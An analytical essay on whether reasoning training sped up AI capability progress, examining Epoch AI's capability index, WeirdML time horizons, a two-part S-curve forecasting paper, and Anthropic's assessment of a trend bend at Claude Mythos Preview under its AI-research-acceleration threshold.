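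Developers also chose which models to train for reasoning. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 remained conventional models while competitors were adding reasoning features. Reasoning training will look more effective than it is if companies give it only to their most promising base models, and less effective if they start with small models because those are cheap to run. Nobody outside the companies knows which tendency was stronger. OpenAI also made ten of the 13 models on the reasoning line but only four of the ten on the conventional line, so some of the gap between the lines may reflect differences between OpenAI and its competitors.

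The sorting becomes cruder after February 2025, because Epoch AI simplifies by treating every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, including Llama 4. This doesn't affect the reasoning line, because Llama 4 didn't set a record, but it ends the conventional line at GPT-4.5. Some later conventional models suggest where that line might have gone. One is Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, four months before a separate "Thinking" version. It scored 140.6. By then Epoch AI's conventional line would have reached 137.9, while a line fitted only to the conventional records since April 2024 would have reached 141.3. Both values are within Kimi K2's margin of error, so its score is only slight evidence for the steeper line.

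Even if conventional models did keep improving quickly, reasoning training might have caused some of that improvement. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, a conventional model from December 2024, describes training it partly on output from an early version of the company's reasoning model R1. Conventional models trained this way are not a clean comparison group, because they don't show how good conventional models would have been if nobody had invented reasoning models.

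### The benchmark that didn't speed up

When there is no clean comparison group of models, one can look for a group of tasks that reasoning training should have helped less. The method for using such a group is called difference-in-differences. Suppose the gardener from the first section feeds one bed of tomatoes and leaves another alone. When the weather warms up, the fed plants go from growing 4 centimetres a week to growing 8, and the unfed plants go from 4 to 6. The estimated effect of the feed is

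$$(8 - 4) - (6 - 4) = 2 \text{ centimetres a week}$$

The gardener can use the unfed bed to measure how much growth the warm weather added, then subtract that to find how much the feed added. This works only if growth in both beds would have changed by the same amount without the feed, even if the beds started out growing at different rates. Researchers call this the parallel-trends assumption. If the fed bed gets more sun, warm weather will help it more, and the gardener will mistakenly attribute that extra growth to the feed.

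The comparison group here would be WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that the tasks' restrictions may explain this, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. The three measures that did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately trained models to do and where a program can easily check the answers.

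If the comparison is sound, it counts against causes that should improve every skill about equally, such as more training compute or better base models, because these should have sped up progress on WeirdML too. It also counts against longer thinking as the whole explanation, since reasoning models can think at length before each WeirdML submission. That leaves training aimed at particular kinds of task, such as reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

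But the parallel-trends assumption is hard to defend here. It requires that, without reasoning training, the pace on the other measures and on WeirdML would have changed by the same amount. If developers had started adding more ordinary programming examples to their training data in 2024, scores could have risen faster on METR's software tasks than on WeirdML's strange ones, and the difference-in-differences estimate would have included that extra gain in the effect of reasoning training. WeirdML also isn't an untreated group, because its tasks involve writing code and a program scores the results. Reinforcement learning on code may well have helped with them, though less than with ordinary programming.

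The benchmark's creator has published results that let us look for such an effect. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the creator asked four AI models to predict how long a typical researcher would take to reach various scores on each task, and used the predictions to calculate time horizons like METR's:

| Model | Release | Time horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 24 minutes (4 to 51 minutes) |
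| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.1 hours (16 minutes to 2.3 hours) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.9 hours (59 minutes to 3.5 hours) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.2 hours (4.2 to 10.5) |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 8.4 hours (5.8 to 13.6) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 14.5 hours (8.6 to 24.1) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 30.6 hours (18.3 to 54.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 37.7 hours (21.6 to 62.4) |

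From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled about every five months. It then more than tripled in the three months before o1-preview, when the earlier pace would have raised it by about 50%. From o1-preview to Claude Opus 4.6, it doubled about every six and a half months. This suggests that the first reasoning model brought a jump on WeirdML but not a faster trend. If so, WeirdML did benefit from reasoning training, and difference-in-differences would miss any benefit it shared with the other measures.

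The absolute times are unreliable because nobody timed people on the tasks. The creator's estimates for three tasks were a third to an eighth of the AI models' predictions. Calibrating the predictions to those estimates lengthened the doubling time over the whole series from 4.8 to 5.7 months, so the trend is more trustworthy than the horizons.

The main weakness is that WeirdML has only about one year of results from before reasoning models, with three record-setters. Checking whether WeirdML and the other measures had been moving in parallel would take several years in which both had ups and downs. Even the pace during that one year is highly uncertain. If the errors in the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet horizons are treated as independent, the 95% range is about 0.2 to 4.3 doublings. That range includes both METR's older pace of 1.7 doublings a year (one every seven months) and its newer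 pace of about 3 or 4. The WeirdML results are therefore compatible with no acceleration, a large one, or a slowdown. Epoch AI likewise warns that it had little statistical power to detect a break, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports no kink in spring 2024 but calls this "not very significant".

### A jump is easier to defend than a faster trend

There is fairly strong evidence that reasoning models were better than conventional models of the same age. The advantage appears in the ECI and probably in WeirdML, and it doesn't depend on the choice of breakpoint. Some of it may come from differences between the base models. Comparing the same base model with and without reasoning training can test this directly.

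The evidence that reasoning training also made later progress faster is weaker. To support that claim, one would want to see the gap between the groups grow steadily while companies were still producing both kinds. These are the best ECI scores in each group to date:

| Date | Reasoning | Conventional | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of September 2024 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 132.7 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 4.0 |
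| End of December 2024 | 142.7 (o1) | 135.2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 7.5 |
| End of February 2025 | 142.7 (o1) | 137.6 (GPT-4.5) | 5.0 |

The gap grew and then shrank, and five months is too short to establish a trend either way. The difference in slope between Epoch AI's two lines comes mainly from reasoning models released after February 2025. There is no conventional line for that period, so any comparison requires a guess about how conventional models would have progressed.

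The choice of guess makes a big difference. The reasoning line reaches 162 by 9 June 2026, when it ends. Extending Epoch AI's conventional line to that date gives about 144, so reasoning models would be 18 points ahead. Extending the steeper line through the conventional records since April 2024 gives 151, which reduces the lead to 11 points. Reasoning models are well ahead in both cases, but the reasoning frontier's pace of 14 points a year is only about 1.3 times that of the steeper line, compared with 2.2 times that of Epoch AI's line.

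If a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning caused the faster trend, progress should slow once that expansion reaches its limits. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that this slowdown would come in 2026 or 2027. Companies could multiply the compute they used for reinforcement learning many times over while it was a small part of total training compute, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part. The essay predicts a similar slowdown if the main cause was using more computation for each answer.

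One commenter on the essay thought that the slowdown had already started. On METR's 80% time horizon, they saw stagnation after GPT-4, then rapid growth, then a return to the old slope at a higher level after o3 in April 2025. This would mean that reasoning training produced a level shift spread over several models. ECI scores so far are evidence against this. Between o3 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose from 147.1 to 162.5, or about 13 points a year, close to the reasoning line's average and well above the old pace. But continued fast progress doesn't refute the reinforcement-learning explanation, because companies don't publish how much of their compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell when the limit should take effect.

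## Can separate curves for base and reasoning capability show what each contributed?

Fitting separate curves for base capability and reasoning to the same time horizons is one way to guess how conventional models would have progressed after February 2025. Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani did this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They mainly wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they say they weren't offering a rigorous forecast. But they also use the two curves to explain past progress, and conclude that reasoning drove the substantial improvements of the previous two years.

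### Base capability times a reasoning bonus

In their model, the time horizon $h$ of an AI model released on date $d$ is

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\, s\bigr)$$

The curve $b$ is base capability, which comes from pre-training (learning to predict large amounts of text) and any later training that isn't aimed at reasoning. The curve $r$ is reasoning capability, and the constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ scale the two contributions. The switch $s$ is 1 for a model that has reasoning training and is using it, and 0 for any other. When $s$ is 0, the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is just the base term. If the base term is 50 minutes and $\gamma_2 r$ is 1.5, a reasoning model has a horizon of $50 \times 2.5 = 125$ minutes. Both curves depend only on the release date, which stands in for everything developers did.

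The data come from METR's original task suite and cover 15 record-setting models. Eight are conventional models: GPT-2, davinci-002 (a version of GPT-3), GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other seven are reasoning models: o1-preview, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (which can also run without reasoning), o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

METR first estimates a horizon for each AI model and then fits a trend to those horizons. Ge and colleagues instead put their formula into METR's equation for the chance of success on a task and estimate all the parameters together. Each model still has its own $\beta$, the steepness of its success curve, but its horizon has to lie on the curve for its date and type.

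They tried three shapes for $b$ and $r$: an S-curve, an exponential, and a spline, which is a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces. The spline version had six coefficients for each of $b$ and $r$. In the S-curve and exponential versions, they required both curves to rise and $\gamma_2$ to be positive, so the fitted contribution of reasoning could be small, but not negative or shrinking.

### Staggered S-curves

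Multiplying the base and reasoning terms is central to the argument. Ge and colleagues think this is realistic because reasoning needs a strong base model to work on, and a strong base model gains a lot from reasoning. If the effects of several technologies multiply and each technology follows an S-curve, a new one can take off as an older one flattens, so total capability keeps climbing.

They prove a theorem about a simplified case, in which $k$ technologies have S-curves of the same shape, spaced $\alpha$ apart in time (with $\alpha$ at least 2):

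$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Long before its inflection, the point where it is steepest, each S-curve grows like $e^x$. The product of $k$ of them therefore starts out growing like $e^{kx}$. Between the first inflection and the last, it is approximately

$$f(x) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

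After the last inflection, $f$ stays between 1/4 and 1, so it has flattened.

The growth rate in the middle phase is the derivative of the exponent, $k - x/\alpha$, which is roughly the number of technologies that haven't flattened yet. With three technologies, growth slows from about $e^{3x}$ to $e^{2x}$, then to $e^{x}$, and then stops. Ge and colleagues note this slowing. On a logarithmic chart, such a curve starts straight and then bends downwards, whereas METR's horizons bend upwards after 2024. The theorem therefore explains how growth could look exponential for a while and then end, but not why it sped up.

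The fitted formula can produce a speed-up because it adds 1 to the reasoning term, which lets reasoning begin with almost no effect and then accelerate the total. In the theorem, by contrast, every technology grows at full speed from the start.

### The results

Ge and colleagues compare the fits by their mean squared error, the average squared gap between the curve and METR's horizons. The last column gives its square root, which is a typical error.

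| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts, S-curves | 203.69 | 14 |
| Two parts, splines | 511.80 | 23 |
| Two parts, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 |
| METR's single exponential | 339.93 | 18 |
| Single S-curve | 27.37 | 5 |

Among the two-part models, S-curves fit the data best by far. Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that S-shaped growth is more plausible within their model than exponential growth. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The single S-curve inflects on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Kwa and colleagues had fitted an S-curve to METR's earlier data and found an inflection point far in the future.

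Ge and colleagues caution that all the errors were measured on the same 15 models used to fit the curves, and that the two-part versions have more parameters than METR's line. They also call the comparison unfair because the curves were fitted by different criteria. METR's line minimizes errors in the logarithm of the horizon, the two-part fits maximize the likelihood of the task results, and only the single S-curve minimizes the squared error in minutes that the table reports.

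If $\gamma_2$ is close to zero, the two-part exponential becomes a single exponential, so it could have matched METR's line, with an error of 339.93. Its error in the table is 2,874.67, more than eight times as large. The two-part S-curve could likewise have matched the single S-curve. Both two-part fits had larger errors in minutes than the single curves because they were optimized for something else, so the two-part exponential's large error isn't evidence against exponential growth.

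The sum of squared errors in minutes also depends almost entirely on the newest models. Missing GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by a factor of two adds 29 to the sum, while missing GPT-5.1 Codex Max's 173 minutes by only 10% adds 299. If errors were measured in logarithms, the GPT-4 error would count about 50 times as much as the other. For METR's line, the four latest of the 15 models account for more than 90% of the squared error in minutes, so a low score mainly means that a curve passes close to those four.

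Ge and colleagues' fit puts the inflection of the base curve in November 2024, two months after o1-preview came out. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection and gains more minutes per month then than at any other time, so their fit has base capability rising fastest that month. The inflection is therefore also weak support for their suggestion that base capabilities stopped improving quickly around 2023 because scaling had become too expensive, and that reasoning has sustained growth since.

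### Two splits with the same totals

The fit can show what reasoning contributed only if it can determine the base curve after October 2024, when the last conventional model came out. The data after that date contain only the product of the base and reasoning terms, so a higher base curve with a correspondingly lower reasoning curve would fit them equally well.

The S-shape limits this freedom only slightly. The table below gives two hand-made versions of the two-part model, both with S-curves for $b$ and $r$. The first uses the paper's inflection dates and a base ceiling of 60 minutes. The second uses a base ceiling of 200 minutes and inflections in November 2025 for base and November 2026 for reasoning. Each cell shows the base term, the reasoning factor and the total, in minutes.

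| Model | METR's horizon | Low base | High base |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 22 | 23 × 1.20 = 28 | 23 × 1.22 = 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 39 × 1.53 = 60 | 45 × 1.35 = 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 44 × 1.70 = 74 | 54 × 1.40 = 75 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 51 × 2.29 = 117 | 77 × 1.53 = 118 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 173 | 55 × 3.14 = 173 | 102 × 1.67 = 171 |

The two versions' totals never differ by more than three minutes, and for the conventional models they are within a minute and a half. METR's margins of error are far wider, with an interval of 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Both versions also have a smaller squared error in minutes than the published S-curve fit. Yet reasoning more than triples the horizon of GPT-5.1 Codex Max in one version and increases it by about two thirds in the other. The same problem arises in dividing progress between compute and algorithms when both grow together.

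Part of the steep rise in the base curve may also reflect the tasks METR happened to have. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI systems. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Conventional models anchor the base curve, and all those in the data from GPT-4 onwards have horizons between 5 and 30 minutes, within the range where difficulty is nearly flat.

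Multiplying the base and reasoning terms is also an assumption, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. In the low-base version, GPT-5.1 Codex Max gets $55 \times 3.14$ minutes. One could also write this as $55 + 118$, with reasoning adding a fixed amount. Both forms fit the data equally well, but they give different estimates of what a better base model would have achieved. Doubling the base term gives 346 minutes if reasoning multiplies it and 228 if reasoning adds to it.

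### The single S-curve's ceiling

We can test the forecasts against later models. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. The single S-curve passes close to both, so its value at the inflection point on 6 June must have been about 103 minutes. That puts its ceiling at about 205 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

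Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling, with a horizon of 289 minutes on the original tasks. METR added it to its results on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but it isn't among the 15 models. METR's wide margin of error includes the ceiling, so this result alone couldn't refute the curve, but it does show that little evidence supported the inflection. From o3 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the horizon doubled about every eight months, clearly slower than the three and a half months of the preceding period. If Opus 4.5, released within a week of GPT-5.1 Codex Max, is used as the endpoint instead, the doubling time is about four and a half months.

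Adding Opus 4.5 to the data leaves the ceiling almost undetermined. An S-curve with a ceiling of about 430 minutes, one with a ceiling of about 1,170 minutes and an exponential with no ceiling all fit the 16 horizons with squared errors within 10% of one another. METR gives the reason in explaining why it doesn't fit S-curves: the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". Well before the inflection date $t_m$,

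$$\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_m)}} \approx L\,e^{-k t_m}\,e^{kt}$$

Doubling the ceiling $L$ and moving the inflection later by $(\ln 2)/k$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged. For a curve about as steep as the one fitted to the 15 models, this shift is only three months.

Claude Opus 4.6 provided a stronger test. METR added it on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper. After correcting its method, METR estimates the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. This estimate uses the revised task suite, so it isn't directly comparable with a ceiling from the old one. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% in the revision, the most of any model METR re-estimated. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

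METR's more cautious estimates narrow the gap. With only private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes, still above the raised ceiling. METR also tried adjusting for errors in the human task times, and the lowest of its combined estimates is 5 hours 9 minutes. Opus 4.6 therefore comes down to the ceiling only with the largest conversion and the harshest set of adjustments. Even those would hardly be enough for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR added that model in May 2026 with a horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

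### The two-part forecast

The paper plots the two-part model's projection but doesn't state its ceiling. The equation allows a rough estimate. At the reasoning inflection, $r$ is 1/2, so the horizon is $\gamma_1 b(1 + \gamma_2/2)$. The eventual ceiling, $\gamma_1(1+\gamma_2)$, is less than $2/b$ times that. Ge and colleagues say that their projection and METR's are similar until about 3 July 2026, so METR's line can be used to estimate the horizon at the reasoning inflection on 6 June. Refitted to the same 15 models, that line reaches about 4.4 hours on that date. If the base curve is nearly flat by then, 18 months after its own inflection, the ceiling is at most about nine hours. If the base curve were only halfway up, the ceiling would be at most about 17 hours.

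Opus 4.6's horizon is above the nine-hour figure on the headline estimate but below it on private tasks. The timing is a clearer test. When Opus 4.6 came out, METR's line was at about three hours, and the two-part projection was close to that. The headline estimate is four times as long, the private-task estimate is more than twice as long, and even the lowest adjusted estimate is well above three hours.

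METR's long-run exponential, which Ge and colleagues were criticizing, also predicted this result poorly. With a doubling time of between six and seven months, it wouldn't have reached 12 hours until spring 2027. Opus 4.6's result is therefore evidence against an early plateau, but it doesn't show that the long-run exponential was right. The faster trend that METR measured among models released since 2024 came closer.

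Ge and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, under a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026). In the abstract, they still place the single curve's inflection in the past, and they now also call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### If the forecast had been right

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the paper first place in a mock hall of fame of misidentified S-curves. The essay accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but argues that the best way to predict when this will happen is to understand the process behind the trend. For example, the airspeed record rose through successive generations of engines, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer who understood the last kind of engine could have worked out its limit, and an economist could have predicted that nobody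 would pay for a successor. For people who don't understand the process, the essay recommends defaulting to Lindy's Law, which predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

The airspeed example also suggests a defence of the two-part model. Ge and colleagues predicted a plateau only if no further breakthrough as large as reasoning arrived. If one arrived in early 2026, their account of 2024 and 2025 could still be correct. But the same defence could be made for any failed forecast, because one can always add another S-curve to the product. It would be convincing only if someone identified the breakthrough from evidence other than the horizons it is supposed to explain.

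A successful forecast wouldn't have shown that the explanation was right either. The low-base and high-base versions would have forecast about equally well through 2025, but they disagree about how much of GPT-5.1 Codex Max's horizon came from reasoning. A record-setting conventional model from November 2025 would have a horizon of 55 minutes in one version and 102 minutes in the other, but the data set contains no such model.

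## What did the bend at Claude Mythos Preview show about how the model was made?

Ge and colleagues had only test results, so they couldn't ask anyone what had made the models better. Anthropic was able to ask when its own benchmark history bent upward in April 2026 at a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company interviewed the people who had built the model before deciding what the bend meant.

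### Why Anthropic measures the slope

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and commits the company to test its models against them. One threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research would produce better AI, which could then speed up research again. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, because a faster pace from hiring more people or buying more chips would not be a sign of the feedback loop that worries Anthropic.

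Anthropic used to check for this with a set of research tasks, because a model that failed them clearly couldn't do much to speed up research. According to the *System Card* (2026), the company's report on Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, the model does better than top human performers on all of these tasks, as did the models just before it. The tasks can therefore no longer show that a model falls short of the threshold.

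Anthropic now also measures how fast its models are improving. It reasons that if there is no overall acceleration, there is probably no AI-driven acceleration. If there is an overall acceleration, someone still has to find out whether AI caused it.

### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic built its own version of Epoch AI's ECI, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It uses the same kind of formula but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection. Few models and benchmarks link the internal data to the public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores with public ECI scores.

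Anthropic took the best score for each of its models, kept only the models that advanced its own frontier, and fitted a two-piece line. It placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, rather than searching for the best breakpoint, and calculated the slope ratio each time. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a ratio of 1.86) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year (a ratio of about 4.3) with the break at Claude Opus 4.6.

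Anthropic also ran two kinds of checks. In ablations, it removed families of benchmarks or groups of models and recalculated the ratio. In a walk-forward analysis, it refitted the whole index as of each earlier release date, using only the data available then. The walk-forward analysis matters because companies develop benchmarks with their latest models in mind. If the curve had appeared to bend at every new model when it came out, another bend at Mythos Preview would mean very little.

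The card describes the slope ratio as relatively stable in the ablations but concludes that the degree of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and the method. The direction of the bend is therefore more certain than its size. Anthropic is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for the model, so only a few determine its score.

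Anthropic doesn't treat the bend as an explanation. The slope measurement, it writes, "does not, on its own, tell us why".

### A ratio that depends on the release date

When the break is at Opus 4.6, only one later model determines the slope after it. Epoch AI avoided this situation in its own search by leaving out breakpoints near either end of the series. Suppose the new model is $e$ points above the old line, the old slope is $b$ points a year, and $\Delta$ is the time since the break in years. If the two pieces connect, as they do in the method Anthropic adapted, the slope ratio is

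$$\text{ratio} = 1 + \frac{e}{b\,\Delta}$$

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, 61 days later. The old line rises by only 2.6 points in that time, so a ratio of 4.3 means Mythos Preview was about 8.6 points above it. If Mythos Preview had come a full year after Opus 4.6 and been the same 8.6 points above the line, the ratio would have been 1.55.

The ratio therefore depends heavily on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the last slope would have been about 45 points a year instead of 67, and the ratio would have been 2.9. If it had announced the model a month earlier, the ratio would have been nearly 9. Either date was conceivable, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, after the company held a special safety review.

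The ratio is just as sensitive to errors in the score. Each point added to Mythos Preview's score raises the ratio by about 0.4. Anthropic calls the model's error bars "quite large", and in its later cards, the 95% intervals for comparable models are 8 to 11 points wide. An error of up to 4 points in either direction could put the ratio anywhere from 2.8 to 5.8.

Even those intervals are probably too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method has the same weakness as removing a random fifth of METR's models. If we treat the benchmarks as a random sample of those Anthropic could have used, the intervals should be about twice as wide.

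### Eight points or eleven?

A slope of 67.4 points a year over 61 days is a gain of 11.3 points. But the forecasting essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart, a gain of only 8. At the old pace, 8 points would have taken about six months and 11.3 points 8.6 months. The essay's title uses the 8.6-month figure, though the essay says its reading by eye may be off.

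Both figures could be right if Opus 4.6 scored about 3 points above the fitted trend, because a connected line starts from the trend and not from Opus 4.6's own score. But figures that Anthropic published nine days later, with Claude Opus 4.7, suggest a smaller jump. In those figures, the old slope is 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the old line. The old line rises 2.3 points in the 61 days after 5 February, so Mythos Preview is 8.1 points above where the line was on that date. That gives a new slope of 48 points a year, about 3.6 times the old one.

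Anthropic reruns the whole fit whenever it updates its data, which may explain why the two sets of figures differ, though the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this. If new data and refitting can lower the top ratio from 4.3 to 3.6 in nine days, its exact value is too unstable to base a forecast on.

### Anthropic's reasons for ruling out AI

Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled the pace of its progress:

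| Reason | What it rests on | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers made the advances that Anthropic can identify | Interviews with the people involved | Nothing directly |
| The bend reflects work done with earlier models, while the policy asks about the new one | The order of events | The argument itself |
| Large gains in individual productivity lead to much smaller gains in overall progress | A staff survey and unpublished estimates | The conversion, under assumptions of their own |
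| Early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions shrank on inspection | Internal follow-up of each claim | Nothing directly |

Only the interviews directly address what caused the bend. The people involved told Anthropic that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models they had at the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information, but the card's section on external testing reports what the model could do and includes no outside judgment of how Anthropic's researchers made the advances.

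Interviews are useful evidence because they describe how people did the work, which no curve can show. But the researchers had to judge how much slower they would have been without AI, and people may overlook help that was spread over many small tasks. The interviews also cover only the gains that Anthropic could identify. Anthropic was also deciding whether its own model had crossed its own threshold, which is a reason to want an independent check.

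The argument about timing is that AI could have sped up the work on Mythos Preview only through models that already existed, so even if AI did cause the bend, the model responsible would not be the one being assessed. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in a footnote to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that this gets the implication backward, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, stronger ones should cause an even larger one. It considers the mistake minor to moderate. Either way, the argument doesn't rule out that AI contributed to the bend.

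The early claims that Anthropic followed up also concern Mythos Preview's contribution to later work. In the first weeks of internal use, some employees said the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic found that each contribution was real but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, since it followed up only claims of success and would have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

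### Four times as productive

In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them than having no AI, and the geometric mean was about a factor of 4. Anthropic thinks overall progress sped up by less than a factor of two, because promising ideas also need compute to test them at scale. It estimates that doubling the pace would require a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly a factor of 40.

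Redwood Research doubts both the survey result and the conversion. It interprets a fourfold gain as meaning that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every employee work four times as fast without AI. For a speed-up of $L$ in this sense, with the amount of compute for experiments unchanged, its estimate of the effect on AI progress is

$$\text{progress multiplier} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

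The 2/3 is the share of progress that comes from better algorithms, which faster researchers can speed up. The remaining third comes from larger training runs, which they can't. The exponent describes how much research depends on people's time as opposed to computing power. Redwood is unsure about it and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible too:

| Exponent | Progress if staff work 4 times as fast | Speed-up needed to double progress |
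|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

With Redwood's preferred exponent, a true fourfold speed-up would have brought Anthropic close to its threshold. Even the lowest exponent requires only about a 20-fold speed-up, half of Anthropic's factor of 40. An exponent of about 0.25 would be needed to match that factor, although Redwood warns that its formula may not hold for speed-ups above 30. Anthropic hasn't published the estimates behind its figure, so outsiders can't tell why the two calculations differ.

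However, Redwood thinks the true speed-up was only about 1.55, which in its formula makes progress 1.18 times as fast. That estimate is for the period when staff already had Mythos Preview, and the weaker models that helped to build it presumably contributed less. If Redwood is roughly right, AI can explain only a small part of even the lowest reported slope ratio, 1.86. Redwood has little confidence in its estimate, but it supports Anthropic's conclusion while rejecting the argument Anthropic gave for it.

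The survey is weak evidence for any precise figure. Anthropic later described it as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses and cautioned against expecting reliable figures from quick reactions. METR also suspects that the answers were too high, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

### A bigger model

Mythos Preview may also have been a larger model that took more compute to train. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information about Capybara, a new tier of Anthropic models larger than Opus. If Anthropic increased compute faster than usual for one model, that model's score would jump and progress would then return to a slower pace. This remains a hypothesis because the essay found no reliable compute figures for Anthropic's recent models. A training run of about $10^{27}$ operations would roughly match the industry's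 long-run trend, but it could still have been unusually large for Anthropic.

This hypothesis is compatible with what Anthropic's researchers said in their interviews. They may have found a way to train a larger model well, in which case the gain depended on combining the research with the compute, much as the transformer became so valuable because compute budgets were growing. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to work out how much each contributed, because neither is a form of automated research. Anyone who wants to know how the model was made does need that breakdown, which none of Anthropic's four reasons provides.

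Another possibility is that the jump looks larger on Anthropic's index than it would elsewhere, because Anthropic may train its models more heavily for the skills its internal benchmarks test. The writer Ramez Naam used a Claude Opus model to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. The essay cautions that its author hadn't verified the analysis and that Naam's score for Claude 3 Opus didn't match the public one, though most of his other scores did.

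Naam's result could differ because his conversion changed the spacing between models as well as the units, or because the public scale allows comparison with models from other companies. Epoch AI's data suggest that this comparison matters. Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic made generally available, is within a point of Epoch AI's line for the best reasoning models from all companies. The agreement is partly automatic, because Fable 5 is the last model used to fit the line and pulls the line towards itself. Still, it suggests that a model far above Anthropic's own trend can be close to the industry's.

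Anthropic's bend can still be real despite this. Anthropic's own earlier models are the right comparison for judging whether its research sped up, as thezvi also argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*.

### Back on the old line

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged Opus 4.7 was the weaker model. Anthropic fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 and found that Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line.

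The slope ratios include only models that advanced Anthropic's frontier, so they exclude Opus 4.7, the first result that counted against a general acceleration. Fitting the last segment to both new models, with the old line kept fixed, lowers the slope from 48 to about 31 points a year and the ratio from 3.6 to 2.3.

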